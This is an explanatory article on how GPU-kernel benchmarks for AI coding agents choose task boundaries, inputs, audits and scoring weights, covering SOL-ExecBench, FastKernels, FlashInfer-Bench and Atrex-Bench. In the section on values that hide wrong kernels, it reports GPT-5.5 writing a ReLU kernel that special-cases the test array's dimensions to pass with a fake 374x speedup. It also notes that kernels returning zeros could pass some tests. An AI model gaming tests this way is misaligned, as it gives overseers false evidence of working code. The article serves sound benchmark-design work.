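                   +--> add --> normalise --> quantise --> next multiplication
layer input -------+     |
                         +--> sum, needed again at the end of the layer
```

A single fused kernel needs only four whole-array transfers. If a benchmark designer cuts the graph into separate tasks, even perfect solutions need more:

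| Position of the cut | Resulting tasks | Fewest transfers |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | add + normalise + quantise | 4 |
| After the addition | add; normalise + quantise | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Before the quantisation | add + normalise; quantise | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Between all steps | add; normalise; quantise | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |

If the cut falls before the quantisation, the second task reads an array and writes it back in a smaller format. Few engineers would optimise that step alone, because the preceding kernel can do the conversion. An agent could get the highest score on both tasks and still produce a slower layer than a mediocre fused kernel would.

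The cut also determines which arrays a task has to return. If the task made from the three steps doesn't return the sum, which the layer needs again later, a kernel could skip writing the sum and finish in three transfers. It would then look faster than any kernel that could work in the real layer.

Cutting at the boundary of a module that contains all three steps avoids both problems, because the fusion stays whole and the surrounding code already shows which arrays go in and come out. But in model code written for readability, the normalisation is often a separate module and the addition is in the layer's code, so a task cut around the normalisation module would split the fusion. The modules in production libraries are a safer guide where engineers have already arranged them around fused kernels.

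Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SOLAR* how much a cut can limit speedup. One of their examples is a linear layer followed by a matrix multiplication. As two separate steps, they move at least 2.03 MB and take at least 1.00 microsecond on an H100. Fusing them removes the intermediate array, which lowers the minimum traffic to 0.99 MB and the minimum time to 0.82 microseconds. For KernelBench's whole networks, treating the operators as one fused graph revealed up to 7.8 times more room for improvement than analysing them one by one. These are theoretical limits that real kernels may not reach, but they mean that a badly placed cut can rule out most of the possible speedup before an agent writes any code.

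### Random cuts, compiler rules and language models

Compiler researchers earlier had to make the same choice about where to divide programs into pieces. A compiler translates a model into code for a particular chip, and some compilers use a separate trained model to predict which version of that code will run fastest. Researchers train this second model on program pieces with measured running times.

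Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues (2020), in *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units*, made random cuts for one of their datasets. They used a random search to try up to 50,000 ways of grouping the operators in each of 104 real programs into kernels. About half of the resulting kernels ran for less than 5 microseconds and contributed almost nothing to total running time. Random cuts made sense because the dataset was for training a predictor that helps a compiler choose between groupings, which requires bad examples too, but the bad groupings would be pointless tasks in a benchmark for kernel writers.

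For a second dataset, the same team used the groupings that the compiler's own rules produced. *TenSet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also used a compiler's rules, which divided 120 network configurations into 2,308 subgraphs. A typical subgraph has a heavy operator and a few light ones, such as a convolution followed by a bias and a ReLU. KernelBench's Level 2 tasks have the same form, but TenSet's light operators are the ones that follow the convolution in a real network.

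Some compiler decisions can't be studied on a subgraph cut from a program. *TpuGraphs*, by Phothilimthana, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2023), has 6,988 fused kernels for studying how to divide one kernel's work into blocks, but it keeps whole programs, with more than 7,700 operators on average, for studying how to arrange arrays in memory. If one operator writes its output in an order that the next can't use, the compiler has to insert a copy, so the best arrangement for each operator depends on its neighbours.

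A more recent rule detects fusions by counting kernels. In *PassNet*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define K(P) as the number of kernels that a compiler launches to run a model's first P operators. Wherever

$$K(P+1) = K(P),$$

the extra operator needed no new kernel, so the compiler must have fused it with earlier ones. Suppose a compiler fuses the three steps in the graph above. The count goes up by one at the addition, stays level through the normalisation and quantisation, and goes up again at the next multiplication. The level stretch shows which operators belong together. Liu and colleagues also extract sequences that recur across a model, such as a convolution followed by a normalisation. Frequent repetition alone doesn't guarantee that a sequence starts and ends at sensible places.

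Rules like these are easy to apply and repeatable, but they can find only the fusions that the compiler already implements. TenSet's rules treat both matrix multiplication and softmax as heavy operators, so they would usually split attention into three subgraphs. FlashAttention is fast because it fuses across those boundaries, so agents tested on a benchmark cut by such rules could not have discovered one of the most valuable kernels of recent years. Compilers also make bad choices fairly often. When Liu and colleagues ran PyTorch's compiler with default settings on 9,526 real subgraphs, 43% became slower end to end.

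The best argument for NVIDIA's method is that a language model can recognise attention as one unit whatever the compiler does with it. But the only stated criterion for choosing subgraphs was importance, so another model or prompt might have produced a different set of 7,400. The subgraphs can also overlap. SOL-ExecBench contains single operations as well as whole decoder layers that include similar operations, so the problems' running times wouldn't add up to the running time of any model. In *GraphNet*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted every graph in their dataset to divide into non-overlapping pieces that a compiler could optimise independently, but they didn't yet enforce this when they published.

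### What sampling did to the mix

The pool needed some balancing because popular designs appear in many near-copies, and a simple random draw would reflect how often people copy code. Liu and colleagues found only 18,086 distinct graphs in 100,000 models. Kaufman and colleagues had 300 times more samples from ResNet variants than from AlexNet variants, so they drew evenly from each type of model.

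A balanced sample of problems doesn't reflect where models spend their running time. In SOL-ExecBench, 35% of the problems are mainly attention, 15% are mixture-of-experts layers, and another 15% are plain matrix multiplications, linear layers, or blocks that alternate these with activations. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) measured running time in real models. In two language models run on an older GPU, library matrix multiplications and FlashAttention took 80% to 86% of the time. In the larger model, four matrix-multiplication kernels alone took 82.8%.

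The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because many attention and mixture-of-experts problems contain matrix multiplications, and Agarwal and colleagues tested only one batch size and shape per model. Even so, plain multiplication is almost certainly under-represented, so the overall score gives little weight to work that takes much of the running time. Qu and colleagues also report that their kernels are furthest from the hardware's limits on plain multiplications and full layers. As a rough illustration, if 80% of a model's running time stayed the same and the rest ran 4.4 times as fast, the whole model would run only 1.18 times as fast.

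NVIDIA could fix this by resampling the existing pool of subgraphs to match the running time of deployed models. Lin and colleagues kept sampling separate from extraction so that others could resample the pool for different goals.

### Are the subgraphs synthetic?

Oliaro and colleagues write that none of their tasks is synthetic, then immediately contrast them with SOL-ExecBench's "LLM-selected subgraphs". This implies that the subgraphs are synthetic, which is mostly wrong about what they compute, because their operators and constants come from real models. Oliaro and colleagues also write standalone tasks with constants copied from a model's configuration. The implication is completely wrong for the 26 problems from FlashInfer-Bench, which no language model selected.

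The objection is stronger when applied to the subgraphs' boundaries. Oliaro and colleagues check that each task captures an operator as it executes in the model, and that its interface matches a module in a production library. NVIDIA's reviewers checked that each problem captured the intended subgraph, but a language model had chosen that subgraph. A subgraph can consist entirely of real operators and still not match any unit that production software runs.

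A SOL-ExecBench solution is a standalone function for one subgraph, so an engineer who wants to use it has to find the corresponding place in the serving software and connect the inputs and outputs. A short wrapper may be enough if the subgraph's boundary matches an existing module. But if the boundary falls inside a fused kernel, the engineer has to split that kernel first, which may lose more speed than the solution gains.

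Solutions can be made usable by means other than module boundaries. FlashInfer-Bench includes a function that inserts the fastest validated kernel into a serving system. Liu and colleagues ask for a compiler pass instead of a kernel. The pass consists of a pattern and a replacement, which the compiler can apply wherever the pattern occurs. Qu and colleagues plan to put their SOL-ExecBench kernels into serving software for models with matching shapes. They expect smaller gains there than on the benchmark, because that software already uses well-tuned kernels.

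## Tasks made by walking a model's forward pass

FastKernels takes its task boundaries from software that serves models to users. Oliaro and colleagues call this method top-down, in contrast to KernelBench's bottom-up combinations. NVIDIA's team also started from real models for SOL-ExecBench, so the case for preferring FastKernels depends mostly on whether production code is a better guide to boundaries than a language model, and on how well the designers checked their tasks.

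### From a model to a task

The construction has five steps:

1. Choose a family of models, such as Llama.
2. Load one model's configuration and architecture from HuggingFace, a company that hosts open models and maintains Transformers, a library with code for hundreds of model designs. The configuration lists constants such as the number of attention heads.
3. Walk the forward pass, which means following the code from input to output and noting each unit that runs.
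4. Write a standalone task for each unit, with the configuration's constants filled in.
5. Give the task the same interface as the matching module in a production library. For language models this is usually vLLM or SGLang, open-source programs that serve a model to many users at once.

The procedure recursively breaks a model into layers, layers into modules, and modules into operators. Level 1 of the benchmark has single operators, Level 2 has groups of operators that engineers would naturally fuse, Level 3 has whole layers, and Level 4 has whole models. Unlike KernelBench's levels, these levels are connected. The code for a Level 3 layer imports its attention module from Level 2, so an agent that has written a faster attention kernel can use it in the layer.

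FastKernels also has tasks for moving data between GPUs, which KernelBench lacks. One Level 1 task is an all-reduce, which adds up arrays from several GPUs and gives each GPU the total. A Level 3 task fuses this operation with the addition and normalisation in a transformer layer.

Oliaro and colleagues explain on the project's website that an agent submits a kernel by putting its file in the folder for the task's level and keeping the baseline's class name and `forward` arguments. The rest of the model can then call the new module the same way it called the old one.

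The third and fifth steps can conflict, because HuggingFace writes its model code mainly for readers and the developers of vLLM write theirs for speed. In the second half of a Llama layer, for example, HuggingFace's code multiplies the input by two separate weight matrices, called gate and up. It applies a nonlinear function, SiLU, to the first result and multiplies it by the second. vLLM joins the two matrices and does one larger multiplication. In simplified form:

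```python
# HuggingFace
down(silu(gate(x)) * up(x))

# vLLM
down(silu_and_mul(gate_up(x)))
```

One joined matrix gives the same results as two separate ones, apart from rounding, but a module written for the joined matrix can't load the separate ones without a conversion. vLLM's normalisation module can also take a second array and do the addition and normalisation in one kernel, whereas HuggingFace does the two steps separately.

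FastKernels seems to give priority to the production code. In the paper's first version (May 2026), Oliaro and colleagues describe the Level 2 tasks as modules "lifted directly from production code". The modules keep their original constructor arguments, weight layouts and rules for the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. So FastKernels probably walks through HuggingFace's code to find which units a model needs, then takes its version of each one from the production library.

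### One layer of Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B is a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights and 32 identically structured layers. It represents each token as 4,096 numbers in BF16, a two-byte format. Attention runs in 32 parallel heads, each with a 128-number slice of the query. Every four query heads share one set of keys and values, so there are 8 key-value heads. The feed-forward module, which is the second half of each layer, expands each token to 14,336 numbers and shrinks it back to 4,096.

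With a 2,000-token prompt, and with the matrices joined as in vLLM, the layer runs these steps:

| Step | Size of output | Weights | Level 1 operator | Level 2 module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise | 2,000 × 4,096 | 4,096 | normalisation | |
| Make queries, keys and values | 2,000 × 6,144 | 25.2 million | matrix multiplication | attention |
| Encode positions in queries and keys | 2,000 × 5,120 | none | position encoding | attention |
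| Attend | 2,000 × 4,096 | none | grouped attention | attention |
| Multiply the result | 2,000 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | matrix multiplication | attention |
| Add and normalise | two arrays, 2,000 × 4,096 | 4,096 | normalisation | |
| Gate and up | 2,000 × 28,672 | 117.4 million | matrix multiplication | feed-forward |
| SiLU and multiply | 2,000 × 14,336 | none | activation | feed-forward |
| Down | 2,000 × 4,096 | 58.7 million | matrix multiplication | feed-forward |

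The whole sequence is one Level 3 task, the decoder layer. It appears once in the benchmark, although the model runs it 32 times. The table omits the final addition because vLLM does it as part of the normalisation at the start of the next layer.

These nine steps use only five kinds of Level 1 operator, since all four matrix multiplications are the same operator at different sizes. In the current version of the paper, Oliaro and colleagues count 13 Level 1 tasks, 6 Level 2 tasks, 1 layer and 1 full model for Llama-3.1. The other Level 1 operators probably include the lookup that turns tokens into numbers, the step that writes to the key-value cache, and the all-reduce. Level 2 also includes versions of some modules that split their weights over several GPUs. In the first version, they counted 15 Level 1 tasks, 5 Level 2 tasks, 1 layer and 1 full model for the same model, so designers have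 some choice about where one task ends and another begins even when the forward pass is fixed.

Tasks from the same layer can differ greatly in importance. The four matrix multiplications use 218 million weights, or 436 megabytes. To generate one token for a single user, the GPU has to read all of them, which takes at least 0.13 ms on an H100. A separate normalisation kernel would move about 25 kilobytes. Yet matrix multiplication and normalisation are each a single Level 1 task.

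### How hundreds of models become 384 tasks

The current version of FastKernels has 384 tasks from 47 architectures: 108 at Level 1, 155 at Level 2, 74 at Level 3, and the 47 complete models at Level 4. That leaves 337 tasks for parts of models. The architectures fall into eight categories:

| Category | Architectures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and mixture-of-experts language models | 7 | Llama-3.1, GPT-OSS |
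| Linear attention and new designs | 9 | Mamba, RWKV-7 |
| Images, video and audio | 6 | FLUX.1, Whisper |
| Multimodal models and encoders | 7 | Qwen3-VL, DINOv3 |
| Small devices and object detection | 5 | MobileNetV4, YOLOv10 |
| 3D, robotics and science | 6 | Pi0, OpenFold3 |
| Recommendation and specialised models | 5 | DLRMv2, BGE-M3 |
| World models | 2 | Oasis, V-JEPA 2 |

Merging near-identical operators from different architectures makes the suite much smaller. In the first version, the Level 1 counts for the 46 architectures add up to 529, several times the number of distinct Level 1 tasks in the current suite. For example, Llama-3.1 and Mistral rotate their queries and keys at different speeds to encode positions, but the computation is the same apart from the table of sines and cosines, so one task can represent both. Oliaro and colleagues map Mistral's normalisation, position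 encoding, attention and feed-forward modules to the same tasks as Llama's.

Merging keeps copies of popular designs from filling the benchmark, a problem NVIDIA handled by sampling. It works less well at Level 2, where the requirement to match production interfaces can keep similar modules separate. CLIP and SigLIP, two similar models that relate images to text, do much the same arithmetic in their attention modules, but the first version of FastKernels lists a separate attention module for each. This may be one reason Level 2 has more tasks than Level 1. Some duplicates also remain at Level 1. The first version has separate files for Llama's RMSNorm and the normalisation in T5, an older language model, although the two use the same formula.

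The 384 tasks are therefore not 384 independent tests of skill. The team also scores agents on only part of the suite, an 11-model subset that uses 133 of the 337 smaller tasks.

### The four audit checks

Oliaro and colleagues audited every task for a correct reference implementation, an operator that matches what the model runs, and the right shapes, data types and interface. They give no examples of faults the audit found, so the faults below are hypothetical unless noted.

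Llama's attention divides each query-key dot product by the square root of 128 before the softmax. A reference without that division would run without errors and give consistent but wrong results, which a correctness check should catch. But a correct reference can still make a poor test. When METR audited KernelBench, it found correct operators whose outputs were so close to zero that a kernel could return zeros and pass. None of the four FastKernels checks tests for such outputs.

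The requirement to match what the model runs would exclude simplified stand-ins, such as an all-reduce with one process. The sum over one process is its own input, so a kernel that copies the input would pass. This happened in the first version's experiments, where one agent's own test setup used a single process and accepted a kernel that gave wrong sums on four GPUs. The requirement could still allow a mixture-of-experts task that runs the right operator on unrealistic data, such as equal numbers of tokens for every expert.

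Checking shapes against the configuration would catch a Llama task with 32 key-value heads instead of 8, or the kind of scaled-down architecture that METR used in its Level 5. But some dimensions also depend on how many tokens arrive together and how many GPUs share the model, which the configuration doesn't specify. If four GPUs split Llama-3.1-8B, each one runs 8 query heads, 2 key-value heads and a feed-forward width of 3,584. A task with a width of 14,336 would match the configuration but have four times the width that each GPU runs. FastKernels gets the missing dimensions by recording the shapes that occur when the models process requests.

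A feed-forward task with separate gate and up matrices would fail on interface because vLLM requires them joined. A replacement could accept the same arguments as the original module and still behave differently. For example, vLLM's fused addition and normalisation kernel saves memory by overwriting its input arrays with the results. If a replacement returned new arrays instead, any surrounding code that relied on the overwriting would read old numbers. For some models, the matching module isn't really production software. The reference for Oasis, which generates Minecraft gameplay, is a research repository, so compatibility with it is worth less to a company than compatibility with vLLM.

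Oliaro and colleagues don't report who carried out the audit, how they tested each property or how many tasks failed. The paper's first version mentions limits on "human-review time", which suggests that people did at least some of the work. METR published the number of KernelBench tasks it removed and the symptoms it looked for. Without similar details for FastKernels, outsiders would have to check the tasks themselves to judge how strict the audit was.

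### When the assembled model doesn't match

Running whole models gives better evidence about the references. Because the tasks fit together, the team could assemble the baseline code into complete models and compare their outputs with those of the leading production or research implementation. A serious mistake in a reference should make the outputs differ. The team ran this comparison for all 47 architectures on Nvidia's B200 GPU and for 46 on the older H200, which doesn't support the remaining model's number format.

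For many models, the measure of agreement is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b, it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the lists are proportional and has no value when either list contains only zeros. Most vision, science and retrieval models scored close to 1. Oliaro and colleagues report failures for three models:

| Model | Purpose | B200 | H200 |
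|---|---|---|---|
| PointTransformerV3 | Analyses 3D point clouds | 0.986, fail | 0.986, fail |
| DLRMv2 | Recommends items | undefined | 0, with identical outputs |
| YOLOv10 | Detects objects | 0.997 for boxes, pass | 0.461 for boxes, fail |

PointTransformerV3 is a near miss on both GPUs. The cause could be a small error in one task or rounding differences that add up over the network, and the published score doesn't distinguish between them.

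DLRMv2 failed on the H200 even though the largest difference between the two implementations' outputs was zero. Both outputs were probably all zeros, which makes the cosine zero divided by zero. If so, the baseline may well be correct, but this run is no evidence of it, because a model that did no work and returned zeros would have matched too. Some of KernelBench's random combinations had the same weakness. The first version of the paper reported a cosine of 1.000 for DLRMv2, so either the code or the test probably changed between versions.

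YOLOv10's results depend on the hardware. The similarity of its confidence scores fell from 1.000 on the B200 to 0.549 on the H200, and the share of its labels that matched fell from 100% to 94.6%. The tasks were the same on both GPUs, so an audit of the source code alone might not have revealed the problem. Oliaro and colleagues warn that the model's apparent 2.61× improvement in response time on the H200 shouldn't count as a gain.

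These failures have little effect on the published ranking of agents, because PointTransformerV3 and DLRMv2 aren't in the 11-model subset and the team scored agents on the B200, where YOLOv10 passed. But the failures show that passing the four checks didn't guarantee a working model.

Language models are harder to judge because even two correct runs of the same model can diverge. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and that changes the text that follows. On the H200, the assembled Llama-3.1 and vLLM's version produced exactly the same text for 28.5% of requests and agreed on the first 140 tokens on average. Qwen3-Next agreed for only 11 tokens on average and matched completely on 1.3% of requests, which could be normal for that model or a sign of a subtle error. Comparing next-token choices after identical text would be more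 informative, and FastKernels does this when it scores agents.

### Two measures of coverage

Oliaro and colleagues claim that kernels from their 47 architectures are enough to rebuild nearly everything in HuggingFace Transformers. They have tested this claim in two ways:

| | May 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Read the model code | Implement and run the models |
| Architectures | 425 | 499 |
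| Covered | 409 (96.2%) | 472 (94.6%) |
| Need a new operation | 5 | 5 |
| Other failures | 2 need an external library, 9 need PyTorch for one step | 16 exceed the tolerance, 6 have no working HuggingFace reference |

For the May audit, 16 language-model agents read HuggingFace's code for each architecture alongside the FastKernels files and listed which tasks could replace each part. The team rechecked by hand the cases where the agents found no coverage, but only sampled the cases where they found coverage. It called the result an "indicative upper bound".

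In the later audit, an agent had to build each architecture from the existing operators, which it could patch minimally but not add to. The team then ran each model on a fixed batch that exercised its important computations. For example, if a model used windowed attention, the input had to be longer than the window. Models that generate text token by token ran for three steps, one to process the prompt and two to generate. Other models ran for one step.

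The later figure is lower, but the library had grown and the team counted differently, so the drop doesn't show that FastKernels got worse. For example, the six architectures whose own HuggingFace code failed count against FastKernels. Without them, coverage would be 95.7%.

Both audits found five architectures that needed a new operation, but only xLSTM, a recurrent language model, is on both lists. The May audit concluded that MRA, Reformer and YOSO needed new kernels, but all three later ran within tolerance on the existing operators. The readers marked Informer, a forecasting model, as covered, but the later audit found that it needed a new operation. Reading the code therefore led to errors in both directions, so the later figure deserves more trust, even though it comes from only a few forward passes per model.

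### What the tolerance allows

The later audit measured the relative L2 difference between the FastKernels output and HuggingFace's:

$$d = \frac{\lVert y_{\text{FastKernels}} - y_{\text{HuggingFace}}\rVert_2}{\lVert y_{\text{HuggingFace}}\rVert_2}$$

The numerator is the overall size of the error, and the denominator is the overall size of the correct output. The threshold depends on the number format: 0.01% for FP32 (four bytes per number), 0.5% for FP16, 2% for BF16, 5% for FP8, and 10 to 20% for four-bit formats. Looser limits make sense for coarser formats because a single rounding in BF16 can change a number by up to 0.4%, and a deep network rounds many times.

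An overall measure can hide large local errors, though. Suppose an output has 10,000 entries of equal size and a faulty program replaces four of them with zeros. The relative difference is √(4/10,000), or 2%, which is within the BF16 limit. A recommendation model with this error would rank four products wrongly and still count as supported.

The difference was exactly zero for most of the architectures. Separate low-precision kernels for the same formula rarely produce bit-identical results across a whole network, so these versions probably called the same underlying routines as HuggingFace, in the same order. If so, those runs are good evidence that the agent connected the operators correctly, but they don't test whether faster kernels would also work in these models.

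Oliaro and colleagues write that they used random weights and HuggingFace's default settings for architectures without a public checkpoint (a file of trained weights). But their results also list default settings for Llama, ResNet and the original vision transformer, which all have public checkpoints. HuggingFace's Llama defaults have traditionally described the first 7-billion-weight model, with a feed-forward width of 11,008 and no shared key-value heads. A run with those settings wouldn't test the grouped attention of Llama-3.1, although the team tested that separately with real weights when it compared the assembled models with vLLM.

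Random weights are adequate for finding a missing operator or a wrongly connected module, but less useful for finding numerical problems. Trained networks often produce a few unusually large values, which are hard to represent in low-precision formats, and a trained mixture-of-experts router sends more tokens to some experts than to others. A randomly initialised network has neither property to the same degree.

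Four architectures count as supported by exception because FastKernels follows a different version of the model from HuggingFace's. This seems reasonable for Kimi-Linear, whose output differed from HuggingFace's by 16.9%, because FastKernels follows vLLM's implementation of the same model. The exception for RWKV is more generous. The May audit listed version 4, the one in HuggingFace, as needing a new kernel, but the later audit counts it as supported because FastKernels has version 7. Without the four exceptions, coverage would be slightly lower, at 93.8%.

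### Which models are missing

Most of the 16 architectures that exceeded the tolerance are recent language or multimodal models, including GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4-preview, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Step-3.7-Flash. Other recent models passed, such as GLM-5, whose difference of 1.92% was just under the limit. A large difference doesn't prove that an operator is missing, since the agent may have made a mistake. But Oliaro and colleagues chose their models to represent the current and near-future frontier, and the audit supports that part of the claim less strongly than the 94.6% figure suggests.

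The percentage counts every architecture equally. HuggingFace's library contains many relatives of BERT, a text encoder from 2018, and each one that FastKernels can rebuild adds as much to the figure as Llama does. Weighting by downloads or GPU time would change the figure, and might raise it, because the most widely used models tend to consist of common operators.

Coverage also doesn't require the top-down method, because most neural networks can be built from a few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax and normalisation. KernelBench's hand-made Level 1 includes many of these, and a list like that might do well on the same audit, though nobody seems to have tried. The suite may also include an operator without timing it at every model's shapes. A convolution kernel that is fast at YOLOv10's dimensions could be slow in an image classifier that FastKernels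 counts as covered.

HuggingFace is a convenient source of architectures because anyone can inspect its code, but it leaves out a large part of the world's AI computation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the architectures of their strongest models. Large companies also run private recommendation systems, which DLRMv2 represents only roughly. The 47 architectures do include some systems from outside HuggingFace, such as the protein-structure model OpenFold3 and two programs for rendering 3D scenes.

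The 47 models had to represent the frontier, and their operators together had to cover as many other models as possible. The second requirement favours unusual designs. RetNet and GLA, two alternatives to standard attention, add operators that Llama lacks, but presumably far fewer people use them than use Llama. Another team with the same requirements could have chosen different models. The list also changed between the two versions of the paper, with GLM-5.2 replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-VL going from one entry to two sizes. The benchmark includes its construction pipeline, so a company whose models are missing could make tasks from its own code and test agents on those.

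## Realistic inputs and strong baselines

Taking a task from a real model determines what the kernel has to compute, but the benchmark's designers still choose the inputs to run it on and the baseline code to time it against. Either choice can change the score for the same kernel. On KernelBench's Level 2, enabling one standard PyTorch setting in the baseline cut GPT-5.5's average speedup roughly in half.

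### Recorded shapes, random values

An input has a shape (the dimensions of the array) and values (the numbers in it). FastKernels takes its shapes from real runs. Oliaro and colleagues ran their models on requests and recorded 12.4 million calls, which covered 87,700 distinct cases. The benchmark times 582 of these, less than 1%, so a kernel could still be slow at sizes that nobody timed. But unlike KernelBench's hand-picked sizes, the timed sizes all occur in practice.

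The values are less realistic. Oliaro and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for synthetic inputs, yet their own kernel-level test fills most arrays with random numbers. This is mostly harmless for timing, because a matrix multiplication does the same arithmetic whatever the numbers are. Real values would also take a lot of space to store. One array from the middle of Llama's feed-forward module takes 57 megabytes for a 2,000-token prompt, so saving an array of that size for each of 87,700 cases would take about 5 terabytes.

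Some operators, though, do different work depending on their input values. In the paper's first version, Oliaro and colleagues describe replaying recorded inputs for these operators. Their main example is the mixture-of-experts layer, where a small router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, process each token.

### Which experts are busy

To find out how much the inputs matter, the team studied the first mixture-of-experts layer of Qwen3-VL-30B, a model for text and images. The layer has 128 experts and sends each token to eight of them. The team measured how unevenly the tokens were spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If expert i receives $x_i$ tokens, n is the number of experts and $\bar{x}$ is the average load, then

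$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2 n^2 \bar{x}}$$

G is 0 when every expert gets the same number of tokens, and it approaches 1 as the load concentrates on very few. The team compared three kinds of input:

| Input | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Random arrays fed directly to the router | 0.232 |
| Real user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations | 0.339 |
| Random tokens, in sequences of the same lengths | 0.480 |

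Random arrays spread the load across experts too evenly, and random tokens concentrate it too much, so a designer couldn't fix the problem by assuming that real traffic is always more uneven than random data. Only 4 of the 16 busiest experts for random tokens were also among the 16 busiest for real requests. Two sets of 16 drawn at random from 128 experts would share 2 on average, so random tokens are little help in predicting which experts will be busy.

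An uneven load across experts can make a kernel faster or slower. Suppose a batch has 128 tokens, which makes 1,024 assignments to experts. If each expert gets 8, the GPU reads the weights of all 128 experts. If 64 experts get 16 each and the rest get none, it reads half as many weights, which saves time because reading weights takes most of the time in a batch this small. With large batches the effect can reverse, because a kernel that divides its work evenly by expert has to wait for the busiest one. Which experts are busy matters mainly when several GPUs share them, since the GPU that holds the busiest experts finishes last. On a single GPU it makes little difference, because all the experts are the same size.

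Oliaro and colleagues measured only the load and did not time any kernels. Their study is good evidence that random inputs misrepresent the routing in this layer, but it doesn't show how much a kernel's speedup would change with real inputs, or whether the ranking of agents would change. It also covers only one layer of one model.

### Values that hide wrong kernels

Incorrect kernels can also pass tests that use random values. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on KernelBench with extra, hidden inputs. The version of the suite it used draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, so every input is positive. For the ReLU task, which leaves positive numbers unchanged, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input as is if it has the exact dimensions of the test array (4,096 by 393,216). The kernel passed the standard check with a speedup of 374×.

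For any other dimensions, the same code runs a correct ReLU. Testing it at new shapes, as Lange and colleagues did with their kernels, would therefore not have exposed the problem, but testing it with negative numbers did. Many real networks use ReLU, and a task taken from one of them would have had the same loophole if it used the same inputs.

The hidden tests run each kernel on four versions of the input: the original, the original multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1. A kernel has to be correct on all four. The negated version caught the most failures, but the rescaled versions caught a different sort of fault, which looks more like ordinary bad numerical code than cheating. One example is a kernel for group normalisation, which has to compute a variance. GPT-5.5 used the formula

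$$\text{Var}(x) = E[x^2] - (E[x])^2$$

which is correct on paper and needs only one pass over the data. On a computer, it can subtract two large and nearly equal numbers. If the values are close to 1,000 and have a variance of 1, the two terms are about 1,000,001 and 1,000,000. Four-byte numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart, so rounding alone can put the answer off by several per cent. The kernel's error was under 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 when they were three times larger, and 0.089 when they were a hundred times smaller.

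This is a reason to worry about random values in FastKernels too, because a kernel with this flaw might pass on random data but fail on the unusually large values in a trained network.

Better inputs don't fix a task whose output is always zero, so Zhang and colleagues excluded three such Level 2 tasks. One of them takes the smaller of each value and 0, then clamps the result to between 0 and 1, which always gives 0.

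### Suites built from serving traces

Two suites go further than FastKernels in taking their workloads from systems that serve users. *FlashInfer-Bench* recorded the inputs to each kernel while four language models ran in SGLang with common settings, using prompts from ShareGPT (a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared). Removing near-duplicates left 79 kernel definitions and 2,474 workloads. The suite saves actual values only where they affect speed or correctness, such as the probabilities from which a model samples its next token. For other inputs, it keeps the shapes and generates random numbers, as FastKernels does.

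The number of workloads doesn't reflect how much time each kernel takes. Sampling has 884 of the 2,474 workloads (36%) because it varies in many ways. Mixture-of-experts kernels have 19 (less than 1%).

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Atrex-Bench, which Alibaba built from its own live services. A tracing tool, attached to running programs on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators, logged which operation launched each kernel, at what shape and for how long. The team selected 30 operators and 440 shapes from 1,303 such profiles of about 20 deployed models. Where the trace lacked a dimension, they took it from the deployment's configuration or filled in a typical value. They rewrote each operator in plain PyTorch and checked the result against the production kernel.

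Atrex-Bench's test values come from a generator that produces random and extreme cases, so the suite takes mainly shapes and running times from production. Those shapes and times all come from one company, whose traced accelerators have a lot of memory and relatively little computing power. Another company's could be quite different.

### Weighting by running time

Production traces allow designers to weight each kernel by the time it takes. In an invented example with two kernels, attention takes 90% of the time and normalisation takes 10%. Agent A makes attention slightly faster, while Agent B makes normalisation much faster. Agent B could score higher if the kernels count equally, and Agent A could score higher if they are weighted by time.

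| | Share of time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 90% | 1.2× | 1.0× |
| Normalisation | 10% | 1.0× | 4.0× |
| Geometric mean | | 1.10× | 2.00× |
| Speedup of the two together | | 1.18× | 1.08× |

By the unweighted geometric mean, B is far ahead. But out of every 100 ms, A's kernels save 15 ms and B's save 7.5 ms. The last row comes from dividing each share of time $w_i$ by the speedup $s_i$:

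$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / s_i}$$

Putting the weights into an ordinary average isn't enough, because B would still win, with 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.30 against 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 1.18 for A.

Yang and colleagues take a weighted arithmetic mean of the share of the hardware's maximum speed that each operator's kernel reaches. Because that share can't exceed 1, a very large gain on a minor operator can't dominate the result. They chose this over a geometric mean because a failed operator scores zero, and a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. The result is best read as average use of the hardware, not as a speedup.

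The weights are very uneven. The main attention operator has 36.1% of the total, and the top five have about 64%. RMSNorm has 56 shapes, more than any other operator, but only 2.5% of the weight. The weights only approximate shares of running time, because the team computes an operator's share separately for the two phases of serving, reading the prompt and generating the answer, and averages the two only if the operator runs in both. If both phases take equally long, an operator that takes half of the generation phase and doesn't run in the other gets the same raw weight as one that takes half of both, although the first uses half as much time.

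Weighting widened the gap between the leaders. Without weights, GPT-5.5 reached a median of 12.9% of maximum speed and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 10.4%. With weights, they scored 10.7% and 5.9%. Opus did well on operators limited by memory traffic, but its median was only 0.9% on those limited by arithmetic, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.5, and most of the heaviest operators are limited by arithmetic. Some of the change may instead come from how the scores are calculated, because the unweighted figure is a median over the operators each model solved, while the weighted one is a mean that counts failures as zero.

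### A faster PyTorch

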